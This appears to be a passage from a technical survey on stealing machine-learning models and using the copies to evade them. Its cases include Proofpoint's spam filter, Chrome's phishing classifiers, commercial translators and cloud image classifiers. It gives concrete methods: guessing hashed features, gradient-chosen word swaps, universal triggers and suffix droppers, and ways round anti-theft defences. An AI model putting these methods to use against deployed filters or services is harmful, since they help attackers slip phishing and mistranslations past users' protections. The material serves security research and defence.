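In the two-feature filter, subtracting one score from another revealed a feature's weight. Real emails differ in many words at once, but a model trained on enough scored emails can estimate the effect of each word. An attacker could also send variations of one email to the live filter without building a copy, but Proofpoint might notice them.

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that an attacker could use the scores to build a copy of the filter and write emails that scored better. The entry doesn't give the copy's agreement with the filter or the share of emails that got through, so the case shows that the attack worked on a commercial security product, but not how reliably.

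NVD published the entry on March 30, 2020, and lists the product as affected through September 8, 2019. The entry links to two Proofpoint advisories, so the company responded publicly, but the entry doesn't describe a fix. For older versions, Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610* (2020) suggests additional filtering rules, which would address the malicious emails but not the leak.

The flaw's official severity rating is based almost entirely on the information it leaks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives a score of 3.7 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. This is probably because such ratings count direct effects on the vulnerable product, and an email that slips past a filter changes no data in the filter. Under NIST's definition for AI systems, however, making the filter accept malicious email is an integrity violation. A customer who relied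 on the rating could underestimate the flaw, because a leak from a filter matters mainly for the evasion it allows.

### Reading the model out of Chrome

Phishing pages imitate the website of a bank or another company to collect passwords. Chrome first checks each page's address against lists of known threats. If the address isn't listed, a classifier on the user's computer examines the page. Google therefore has to deliver the model to everyone who installs Chrome, including attackers.

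In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted this model with debugging tools. They read it from the browser's memory, whereas Pearce and Landers had to infer Proofpoint's model from its answers. The classifier was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules. Apart from the first, which is a constant, each rule has a weight W and one to four features, such as a phrase on the page or part of its address. Each feature has a value V between 0 and 1, and the model computes

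x = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ · (Vᵢ₁ · Vᵢ₂ · …)

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

A feature that is missing from the page has a value of 0, and a rule with any missing feature adds nothing. A page passes if its score is below 0.5, that is, if x is negative. Otherwise, Chrome sends the page's address to Google's servers for a final decision. A page that fools the local model therefore also avoids the server check.

Liang and colleagues recovered the weights directly. To hide the features, Google had stored only their hashes, codes easy to compute from text but practically impossible to reverse. An attacker can still hash a guess and see whether the code matches. The researchers tried phrases from large text collections, parts of web addresses and short combinations of letters. The running times they list add up to about 26 hours. These searches, together with 14 features already recovered from the browser, gave them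 815 of the 1,009 features.

| Rules | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,130 | 1,807 | 196 | 127 |
| The 100 that raise the score most | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| The 100 that lower the score most | 77 | 21 | 2 |

This incomplete knowledge was enough to evade the filter. Liang and colleagues altered 100 recent phishing pages in two ways, adding features that lower the score or removing features that raise it, and each method worked on all 100 pages. Adding six phrases to one page, which imitated a bank's login page, lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. This means x fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, or roughly 1.25 per phrase.

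According to Liang and colleagues, Google's developers had expected such attacks on their server-side classifier to be limited or expensive, because they thought a phisher couldn't disguise a page from the classifier and still have it work and look like the site it imitates. That reasoning failed for the model in Chrome because the researchers knew the rules and could choose changes that visitors wouldn't notice. An altered page also works against every user who has the same model.

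### Did the attacker need the rules?

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, tested how much an attacker must know about Chrome's classifier to evade it. One version of their attack used the classifier's rules and weights, another used only the rules, and a third used only the scores returned for submitted pages. All three succeeded every time, took less than a second per website on average, and preserved the pages' function and appearance.

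An attacker who could see the scores therefore didn't need to steal the model. The second version also suggests that changing the weights often is a weak defence. Lei and colleagues report that Google retrained the model daily, which would make stolen weights out of date, but an attacker who knows the rules can evade the model without them.

They also tried altered pages on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender whose design they didn't know. In the best case, 81.25% of the pages got past it. Bitdefender had kept its model secret, but an attacker could still use Chrome's classifier as a surrogate for it.

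As a defence, Lei and colleagues propose comparing the structure of each new page with phishing pages that the classifier caught recently. Their tool, Pelican, recognised all 915 altered pages in their test. It doesn't require the model to be secret, but it needs an earlier page to compare with. A phisher who tests a page in private and publishes only the altered version might leave Pelican with nothing to compare it to.

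### Google's newer detector

Neither Liang and colleagues nor a 2023 follow-up study reports a reply from Google, but the company changed the detector. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024) examined Chrome's code from 2019 to 2023 and found that Google had added visual features and a model it could update separately from the browser. Google claims a newer model is 2.5 times better at identifying malicious sites and phishing, according to the trade site Chrome Unboxed. That figure doesn't measure how well the model resists pages built to evade it.

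In a draft of their 2016 paper, Liang and colleagues recommended deep neural networks as a defence. They argued that even someone with the whole network couldn't work out which parts of a page to change. In the published version, they dropped the proposal and called protecting models on users' computers an open problem.

Several members of the group later tested a deep network that Google had added to Chrome. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, by Miao, Feng and colleagues, describes how Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 × 48 pixels and enlarges it again for the network. The network then gives the page one score for being harmless and 18 for different types of phishing. Google had stored the network in a compact format in which gradients can't be computed. The researchers extracted it and rebuilt it in a standard format, which let them use gradients to alter the screenshots.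 The compact format therefore protected the network no better than gradient masking would have.

All 135 real phishing pages that the network had detected evaded it after the changes. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average, without a graphics processor. Computer science students who saw each page for five seconds correctly located a change in only 34.0% of cases, and they reported changes in 33.1% of cases where there were none. The 2016 method still worked against the older classifier, which Chrome continued to run alongside the network.

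Miao and colleagues then tried two defences. After adversarial training on 50 of the altered pages, the network detected all of the other 85. Filtering out small irregularities in the screenshots let it detect 92 of the 135 pages without further training. These results are encouraging, but the researchers report no false-alarm rates and didn't test attackers who adapted to the defences. Google would also have to ship the improved network to users, so an attacker could extract it and repeat the attack.

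### How a filter differs from a paid service

The main reason to keep a security filter secret is to stop attackers from practising evasion on it, not to protect revenue. But Chrome's users have the model itself, and an attacker might also buy a commercial filter and test messages on it.

A paid service can also charge for each query and close suspicious accounts, but a mail filter has to accept messages from strangers, who don't need an account with the filter's maker. Lei and colleagues assume the attacker can make unlimited queries because a limit would also restrict ordinary use. When the model runs on the attacker's computer, the provider can't see the queries, so it can't check them with detectors such as PRADA.

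Proofpoint could have filtered the same messages without putting the scores in the headers. This would have made copying harder, as withholding scores did for the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. But a sender with access to a mailbox behind the filter can still see which messages arrive. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only this information, and a filter can't withhold it without failing to deliver legitimate mail.

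Neither theft relied on techniques for fooling models. Pearce and Landers collected emails that already had scores, while Liang and colleagues used debugging tools and guessed the hidden features.

### Evidence from outside research

No publicly documented case from 2024 to 2026 appears to involve criminals copying a deployed detector and then using the copy to evade it. PromptRiskDB classifies the Proofpoint case as an exercise, carried out by researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security.

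PromptRiskDB reports two other, similar cases. In one, a red team (testers who act as attackers) prepared adversarial examples offline and then used them successfully against a live Microsoft Azure service. The team had the target model and its data, so it didn't need to build a copy from the model's answers. In the other, testers altered malicious network traffic until a detector classified it as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

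PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes a real incident in which adversarial phishing pages appeared in the logs of a commercial detector. The attacker is unknown, and the summary doesn't mention a copied model.

The lack of documented cases may mean that criminals rarely copy detectors, since sending many versions of a page and keeping those that get through takes less skill. But the absence of cases is weak evidence that copying doesn't happen, because a detector's logs don't record an attacker's tests on a copy. According to MITRE, attackers' preparation is difficult to counter because they can do some of it offline, including training a model to practise on.

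## One copy used for both purposes: commercial translation services

The researchers who copied spam and phishing filters wanted to practise attacks on the copies. A thief could use a copy of a commercial translator in the same way, and could also sell its translations. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, measured how good the copies were, and then used them to make the original services mistranslate.

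Mistranslations can do harm. The paper mentions a person who was arrested after Facebook translated an Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them". That error was accidental, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for errors systematically.

### Training a translator on another translator's output

Developers usually train a translator on sentences paired with human translations. A thief needs only the original sentences, because the service supplies the translations. Wallace and colleagues sent English sentences to each service, stored the German text it returned, and trained their own network on the resulting pairs, without using any output probabilities.

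The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores how much a translation overlaps with a human reference, from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the translation's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, and it penalises translations that are too short. If the reference is "other places around the country had similar rooms" and the translator writes "in" instead of "around", 7 of 8 words match, but only 5 of 7 two-word sequences do. Because BLEU compares only wording, a good translation in different words can score badly. BLEU can also measure how closely the copy's output agrees with the target's.

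In a first test, the researchers copied a German–English translator they had trained themselves. The target's BLEU score was 34.6. A copy with the same architecture, trained on the same source sentences, scored 34.4. Another copy, with a different architecture and trained on three times as many sentences about other subjects, still scored 33.8.

The first copy's translations had an overlap of 69.7 with the target's, and the second copy's had an overlap of 63.2. Two models trained separately on the same human translations had an overlap of 62.1, so even the second copy was slightly closer to its target than a model trained on the target's own data would have been. When trained on the same source sentences as the target, the copy also learned faster, probably because machine translations are simpler than human ones.

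### The copies of Google, Bing and Systran

For English–German, Wallace and colleagues used about 4.5 million sentences from a public research collection. They tested the copies on news and on transcripts of talks, a kind of text the copies had not been trained on.

| Service | News: service | News: copy | Talks: service | Talks: copy | Overlap on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
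| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

The copies were almost as good as the services. The thief gained even more for Nepali–English, which has few public translations to learn from. Google scored 22.1, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. In the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, a thief who already had good public labels gained little from the target's answers.

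Translating the English sentences would have cost $12,803 with Google and $6,000 with Bing at official prices. The researchers estimate that an attacker could pay about $10 by using a service's free demonstration page. At five seconds per sentence, the work would take 6,207 machine hours on rented computers, the cheapest of which cost $0.0016 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy. The $10 estimate assumes that the demonstration page has no query limit, as was common. A limit would have raised the price considerably, but $6,000 is still little for a competitor.

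A copy can outperform the original. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) describes work in which copies trained on the outputs of several services at once outperformed those services in translation and sentiment analysis.

### Choosing words with the copy's gradient

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can't change a word slightly. The copy does, however, represent each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute how the loss changes with those numbers. The loss here is low when the copy produces the wrong translation the attacker wants. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the loss by about

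(e′ − e) · ∇L

Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient there is (2, −1). A replacement at (0, 1) changes the loss by about −2, one at (1, 2) by about −1, and one at (2, 1) by about +2, so the first looks best. The formula is only approximate for such large jumps, so the researchers took the 50 replacements with the lowest estimated loss at each position, ran them through the copy and kept the one with the lowest actual loss. They repeated this until the attack worked.

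They used the method for four kinds of attack:

- A *targeted flip* changes a few input words so that one chosen word in the translation becomes another chosen word.
- *Malicious nonsense* replaces as much of a sentence as possible without changing its translation. An attacker could use it to write apparent gibberish that the service turns into an offensive sentence.
- A *universal trigger* is a phrase that spoils the translation of almost any sentence to which the attacker adds it.
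- A *suffix dropper* is a phrase that makes the translator leave out both the phrase and whatever follows it.

Google correctly translated a sentence about a temperature of 100°F. In one targeted flip, the researchers changed the number to 102, and the German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is 72°F.

The first two attacks used 200 ordinary news sentences. The goal of the flips was to turn a randomly chosen word of the translation into its opposite.

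| Service | Flips: worked on the copy | Flips: transferred | Nonsense: worked on the copy | Nonsense: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

The paper describes the transfer figures as shares of the attacks that worked on the copy. For Google's flips, that would be 22.0% of 175 sentences, or 38.5, which isn't a whole number. The figures fit better as shares of all 200 sentences, in which case about 25% of the flips that worked on the copy also worked on Google.

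The researchers tried the other two attacks on one service each. When they added the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to a sentence, Systran's translations had a BLEU score of 5.46 compared with its original ones. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two trials, so the choice of word mattered much more than the added length. The suffix dropper worked on Bing for 76 of 100 test sentences.

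### How much the copy contributed

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the attacks needed a copy by training a network of the same design on the same public collection, but with its human translations instead of Google's. Attacks built on this network fooled Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the copy's rate. They don't name the type of attack, but the comparison fits the 17.5% for nonsense. Theft therefore roughly doubled the transfer rate, but some attacks worked without it.

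The difference matters less to an attacker who can test inputs on the live service. If each attempt succeeded independently, ten attempts with a 17.5% success rate would give an 85% chance of at least one success, and ten with an 8.8% rate would give 60%. An attacker with the copy needs fewer attempts, which helps most when the provider limits or monitors them.

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) combined theft and deception in the same way for text classifiers. Their targets, which classified reviews by sentiment or texts by topic, were versions of BERT, a public language model, that the researchers had each trained further for one task. The attacker also started from public BERT and queried the targets with other reviews or news articles. When the attacker made as many queries as the target had training texts, the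 copies were 0.2 to 8.9 percentage points less accurate than the targets. At Google's prices for similar services, the queries would have cost between $7.10 and $520.

The attacker then used the copy's gradient to find the most influential words in a text and put typing errors into them. Between 35.5% and 64.9% of the altered texts fooled the target, depending on the task. Three methods that don't use gradients did worse on every task, with success rates between 16.1% and 52.9%.

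He and colleagues conclude that the copy makes the target more vulnerable. But the results of the three other methods also change with the number of queries used to train the copy, so the researchers apparently ran those methods on the copy too. If so, the comparison measures how much the gradient helps an attacker who already has the copy. The test with human translations is better evidence of how much the copy itself helps.

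Their results for different architectures support what Juuti and colleagues found on digits. Copies based on the smaller version of BERT were between 89.3% and 90.5% accurate at sorting news, whichever of six networks they imitated. The copies' transfer rates ranged from 27.7% to 47.5% and were highest when the target had the same architecture.

### A translation chosen to misdirect the copy

A provider has to give customers the translations they order, but it can choose among several acceptable ones. Wallace and colleagues propose returning the one least useful for training a copy of the provider's model. They adapted the idea from prediction poisoning, a defence for image classifiers.

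Training on a translation moves the copy's parameters along a gradient g. A slightly different translation gives another gradient, g̃. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, a step along g̃ makes only half as much progress in the direction of g as a step of the same length along g itself. The provider therefore looks for a good translation with a large angle:

1. Produce the usual translation and 100 alternatives.
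2. Discard every alternative whose BLEU score against the usual translation is below a threshold, such as 90, 80 or 70.
3. Compute the gradients for the remaining ones. The provider doesn't know the copy's parameters, so it uses ten versions of a translation model saved at different stages of training.
4. Return the alternative with the largest angle, or the usual translation if no alternative passes or the angle is below average.

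Under these rules, between 62% and 73% of sentences kept their usual translation. The changes to the others can be small, such as "other sites in the country" instead of "other places in the country".

In one setting, the defence lowered the target's BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The target's lead over the copy grew from 0.1 to 1.1 points, but the provider's customers got slightly worse translations. The provider also has to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence and compute their gradients. This work can run in parallel, but it takes far more computation than an ordinary translation.

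The researchers also built nonsense attacks on the copies and tried them on the target.

| BLEU threshold | Overlap of copy and target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The same measure hindered both attacks, and affected deception more than the quality of the stolen copy. But it can't reduce the transfer rate to zero, because separately trained translators share weaknesses. Attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two models that the researchers trained on separate halves of the data. Taking this as the minimum, they estimate that the defence prevented 20–40% of the additional errors that the copy made possible. An attacker who builds a surrogate from public translations never sees the altered ones, so the defence doesn't affect that attack.

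Other measures would work against only one of the attacks. For example, a provider could use a language model to reject ungrammatical input. This might stop the nonsense attack, but it wouldn't hinder a thief who sends ordinary sentences.

### Altered scores and the two attackers

A classifier's provider can alter the scores instead of the wording. He et al. tried two ways: smoothing, which makes the scores more equal without changing their order, and noise, which adds a random number to each score. The table shows the results for news topics, where σ sets the amount of noise.

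| Change to the scores | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Strong smoothing | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 94.3% | 90.1% | 40.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.20 | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.50 | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

Moderate noise hardly affected the thief but made the service noticeably harder to fool. Withholding the scores worked slightly better, with a transfer rate of 33.0% and no loss of accuracy for customers. Strong smoothing raised the transfer rate on all four tasks, perhaps because it makes the small scores for unlikely classes easier to learn from.

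At the highest noise level, the copy was more accurate than the service on every task. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of training examples, but a customer who asks once gets the full error. A provider that relied on that much noise to stop theft would give its paying customers worse answers than the stolen copy would.

Noise works better against attackers who estimate the target's gradient by sending it nearly identical inputs. The differences between the scores are tiny, so very little noise can hide them. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) tested noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 and reports that the defence also held when attackers repeated their queries. Averaging n answers reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so reducing it a hundredfold takes 10,000 repetitions. Noise this small would not noticeably hinder theft,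 since the much larger amounts He and colleagues tried achieved little.

### Attackers who adapt to altered answers

Wallace and colleagues didn't test their defence against a thief who knew about it. Such a thief might send several versions of each sentence and train on the wording that most of the translations share. Researchers have since studied three ways to get around defences that alter a classifier's scores.

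The simplest way around these defences is to ignore the scores. Most of the defences leave the most likely class unchanged so that customers still get the right label, and *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) points out that they therefore fail against an attacker who uses only labels. An early proposal, *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), accepted this limit and aimed only to give the attacker nothing useful beyond the label. At best, such a defence protects the model about as well as withholding the scores, while still letting customers see approximate ones.

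An attacker can also average repeated answers to remove random noise, or work backwards from an altered answer to the original. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who knows how the provider alters scores. The attacker applies the same alteration to many possible score lists and records the results in a table. When the service returns an altered answer, the attacker looks up every original that would have produced it and trains on their average. If only one original fits, the attacker recovers it and the alteration gives no protection.

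Tang and colleagues therefore choose alterations that leave the attacker as uncertain as possible about the original scores. They report much better protection against adaptive attackers than earlier defences, with less harm to customers. However, their method keeps the most likely label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels.

In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked services that return lists of image features instead of classes. Their attack first detects which defence the provider uses, then reconstructs the unaltered features with a generative model. This raised the copies' accuracy by up to 24.63%, even when the provider combined several defences.

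To mislead an attacker who uses only labels, the provider has to return some wrong labels. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes returning them only for inputs that look unlike the target's normal data. It argues that prediction poisoning leaves altered answers correlated with the true ones and needs several orders of magnitude more computation. But some customers also send unusual inputs, so they can get wrong labels too. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports a test on small photographs in which the strictest setting of adaptive misinformation lowered the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%. *Let Them Steal* (2026) still considers this kind of trade-off between protection and accuracy an obstacle for services where quality matters.

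Researchers often test such defences only against theft. With *D-ADD* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, stolen copies were little more accurate than random guessing. The tests left out attacks like Papernot's, on the grounds that they are meant to create adversarial examples and produce inaccurate copies anyway. But adversarial examples made with an inaccurate copy can still fool the original model, as the attack on MetaMind showed, so it is unclear from these results whether D-ADD would prevent deception.

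Providers can also mark their answers by altering them, so that a copy trained on those answers can later be recognised. *CATER* (2022) does this for services that generate text. Tang and colleagues note that marks don't stop a thief from keeping the copy private and using it to prepare other attacks.

Tests on language models have also had mixed results. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that changes a model's word choices to make its answers less useful for training a copy. The changes often produced repetitive passages, and deleting these before training significantly raised the copy's accuracy without extra queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the same defence weakened one copying method but had little effect on two others.

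## Adversarial examples and adversarial training as help to the thief

A thief who pays for each query wants answers that reveal as much as possible about the target. Adversarial examples are useful for this because they tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where a copy is most likely to be wrong. In 2020, researchers used them to copy six image classifiers on commercial platforms, using 1,500 to 3,320 queries for each classifier. Adversarial training, the usual defence against such inputs, may also help thieves, although the evidence is weaker.

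### Why queries near a boundary reveal more

In the two-feature filter, the target blocks a message when 2·x1 + x2 − 4 > 0, and the attacker's rough copy blocks it when x1 + x2 − 3 > 0. The two disagree on about 9% of messages, so most random queries only return the label the copy already predicts.

Suppose the attacker instead sends pairs of messages that lie just on either side of the copy's boundary, such as (2, 0.9) and (2, 1.1). The copy passes the first and blocks the second, but the target blocks both. Except where the two boundaries cross, the target gives both messages in a pair the same label, so the copy is wrong about one of them. Half of these queries therefore reveal an error the attacker can correct, compared with one in eleven random queries.

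*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric version of this argument. For a linear classifier with p features, p points on the boundary are normally enough to determine it. In the filter, (2, 0) and (0, 4) determine the whole line. A random point's label shows only which side of the line the point is on, so the attacker needs many more random points.

The attacker doesn't know where the target's boundary is and has to search near the copy's boundary. If the network has a complicated boundary and the copy is poor, the attacker may search in the wrong places.

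### Copying commercial image classifiers

The attack by Yu and colleagues has five steps:

1. Take a public network that someone has already trained on a large image collection, preferably for a related task. This is the first version of the copy.
2. Collect unlabelled photographs of the kind the target classifies.
3. Alter each photograph so that the current copy misclassifies it, but with little confidence.
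4. Send the altered photographs to the service and record its answers.
5. Retrain only the last few layers of the copy on these answers, then repeat with new photographs.

For step 3, they compared three existing methods with their own, FeatureFool. It uses the features that a layer inside the copy computes from an image. The attacker picks a source photograph s and a guide photograph t from another class, then searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

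d(x′, s) + λ·max(D(φ(x′), φ(t)) − D(φ(x′), φ(s)) + M, 0)

Here φ gives an image's features, D is the distance between two sets of features, d measures how much the picture has changed, and λ balances the two terms. With M = 0, the second term vanishes once the features of x′ are as close to the guide's as to the source's. A larger M pushes them further towards the guide, so the attacker can use M to control how far the image goes past the boundary.

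The table shows the accuracy of the targets and of copies made with unaltered photographs or with FeatureFool, at the largest budget reported for each service.

| Service and task | Queries | Price | Target | Copy, unaltered photographs | Copy, FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 79.22% | 88.14% |
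| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 76.10% | 91.60% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 58.10% | 70.76% |
| IBM, faces | 3,320 | Not reported | 84.94% | Not reported | 83.73% |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | Not reported | 89.22% | 60.10% | 88.14% |

Yu and colleagues themselves trained the Microsoft, IBM and Google models on those companies' platforms. The Clarifai and Face++ models were the companies' own products, so those two cases are stronger evidence of a threat to a real business. The researchers reported the attack to all five companies. Face++ replied and encouraged them to test its other services.

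Altering the photographs raised the copies' accuracy by 6 to 28 percentage points. Yu and colleagues write that this advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows, but between the middle and largest query budgets it shrank only for traffic signs and emotions. It grew slightly for Microsoft's flower classifier and Clarifai's offensive-image classifier.

Adversarial examples only partly explain the low prices. Unaltered photographs alone produced a traffic-sign copy with about 90% of the target's accuracy, because the thief started from a trained network and had thousands of suitable photographs. By contrast, Juuti and colleagues started with 430 photographs of signs and used about 110,000 queries. FeatureFool also saved few queries compared with Papernot's Jacobian-based method, which took 2,550 queries to produce a copy of Microsoft's flower classifier with 81.76% accuracy. FeatureFool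 reached the same accuracy after about 2,000.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of agreement. The traffic-sign copy and its target could agree on anywhere from 54% to 98% of test images, depending on whether they made the same mistakes. The target was weak compared with the classifier that Juuti and colleagues trained for the same collection, which was 95% accurate. Yu and colleagues don't report whether adversarial examples built on the finished copies fooled the services.

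Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, did measure agreement for a copy of Clarifai's service. It reached 95.1% with 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16. Their copy first learns general patterns from unlabelled photographs. The attacker then sends the service the photographs on which the copy's scores have the highest entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the copy's score for class i. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the copy scores each at 50%, and 0.06 when the scores are 99% and 1%. The attacker still looks for inputs near the copy's boundary, but chooses them from existing photographs instead of creating them.

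Zhao and colleagues argue that a copy trained on few answers overfits, meaning it fits those answers but does badly on new images. The copy's boundary may then never approach the target's, so searching near the copy's boundary is less useful. They report up to 35% higher agreement than earlier attacks, including CloudLeak, and say that adversarial examples built on their copies also transfer better. A thief can therefore benefit from uncertain inputs without using techniques for fooling models.

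The choice of queries also affects detection. Yu and colleagues tested PRADA, which looks for unusual spacing between queries, on the traffic-sign attack. At a threshold of 0.92, PRADA missed FeatureFool with a large M but caught it after 130 to 150 queries with two smaller values of M. At 0.97, it caught every version after 110 queries. But in their tests, raising the threshold could produce false-alarm rates of up to 93%.

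They propose checking whether each query is an adversarial example by comparing its features with those of ordinary images. Their detector caught up to 91% of the altered queries. A provider could use such a detector against both threats, but the photographs that Zhao and colleagues sent were unaltered, so it would have nothing to detect.

### Is a hardened model easier to copy?

Adversarial training changes the decision boundaries and scores that a thief tries to learn. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) present the first test of whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy, and they conclude that it does.

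They trained classifiers for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, and copied each one with Knockoff Nets, the attack that sends unrelated images. The thief sent pictures of clothing to the MNIST classifiers and up to 50,000 ImageNet photographs to the others. The thief saw the targets' full scores, and the copies had a different architecture from the targets.

The researchers hardened each target by making adversarial examples from its training images, adding them to the training set and retraining the model. They made the examples with two methods, the fast gradient sign step and a version with many smaller steps, and used four values of ε from 0.03 to 0.15 for each. This gave eight hardened house-number classifiers to compare with one ordinary classifier. The table shows how often the copies agreed with their targets.

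| Target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| Hardened, average of eight | 62.3% | 75.6% | 86.1% |
| Hardened, lowest and highest | 59.7–65.8% | 72.6–78.7% | 84.6–87.4% |

The copies' accuracy was always within one point of their agreement with the target. At 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary target was 57.17% accurate, and copies of hardened targets were between 59.36% and 65.39% accurate. Copies of hardened targets had an average lead in agreement of 4.8 points at 15,000 queries, but only 1.3 at 50,000, where one hardened target was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Hardening may therefore save a thief some queries, but it made little difference to a thief who made 50,000.

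Khaled and colleagues report that copies of hardened models had up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary models. For house numbers, the largest ratio at these three budgets was 1.14. The 1.2 figure probably comes from another budget or another set of images, for which the paper gives only charts.

These results call for caution because all eight hardened targets are compared with the same ordinary target. If the copy of that target turned out poor by chance, hardening would look worse in all eight cases. The paper's table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated attacks. It also gives identical figures for two hardened targets at both smaller budgets, which is probably a copying error.

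The form of adversarial training may matter too. Khaled and colleagues added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the ordinary images, so the hardened targets had more training data. All eight were slightly more accurate on ordinary house numbers than the unhardened target. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy instead. When Szyller and Asokan replaced every training image with an adversarial version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 88%. Khaled and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to models hardened in that way.

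Khaled and colleagues suggest that the altered boundaries and scores make a hardened model easier to extract, but they don't test which is responsible. A hardened model has to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. This may remove small bends in its boundary, so that a thief needs fewer points to trace it. Alternatively, its scores may carry more information about each query. Repeating the experiment with labels alone would help separate these explanations, because withholding scores should remove the thief's advantage only if the scores cause it.

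The thief may also get a more robust model. Khaled and colleagues found that copies of hardened targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of ordinary targets. However, they describe these examples as built to fool the target, so the results don't show that a copy would withstand examples built using the copy's own gradient.

Khaled and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples built on the copies fool the targets, so we don't know from their experiment whether hardening also helps someone who steals a model in order to fool it. Such an attacker might get a copy that agrees more closely with the target, but the target itself would be harder to fool.

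### Proofs of ownership that conflict with robustness

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that a suspicious model came from its own. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined adversarial training with three ways of proving ownership:

- A *watermark* consists of unusual images to which the provider assigns arbitrary labels during training. A model that gives the same labels is probably the provider's.
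- *Radioactive data* are training images with tiny changes that people can't see. A model trained on them has a lower loss on the changed images than on the originals.
- *Dataset inference* changes nothing in the model. It tests whether a suspect model treats the provider's private training images in the same way as the provider's model does.

Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models, with ten runs for each combination. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the hardened model classifies correctly. The radioactive signal is the difference in loss, which Szyller and Asokan require to be at least 0.01 to prove ownership.

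| Images | Robust accuracy | With watermark | With radioactive data | Radioactive signal | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 88% | 95% | 0.284 | 0.001 |
| Clothing | 69% | 51% | 69% | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 81% | 0.202 | 0.003 |

Adding a watermark made the model easier to fool. Robust accuracy fell by 18 points for clothing and 17 for CIFAR-10, although the watermark still worked on 97% to 99% of its images. The 7-point drop for digits was below the 10 points that the researchers count as a conflict, and results varied widely between runs. They suspect that the network represents the watermark images similarly to ordinary ones. The arbitrary labels would create small regions near ordinary images where the model answers wrongly, and an attacker could reach these by changing an image slightly.

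When a model was adversarially trained on radioactive data, it remained robust, but the provider could no longer prove ownership. Marking the images uses a search similar to the one for adversarial examples. Adversarial training then replaces every training image with an altered version, which removes the difference that the provider wants to measure.

Dataset inference worked as well with adversarial training as without it. But it also identified some independently trained models as stolen, even when they had learned from the same kind of data as the provider's model but shared none of its training images, so a provider that relied on it could accuse an innocent competitor.

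Szyller and Asokan looked for the watermark and the radioactive signal in the provider's own model, so their results don't show whether a copy made through queries would carry either one.

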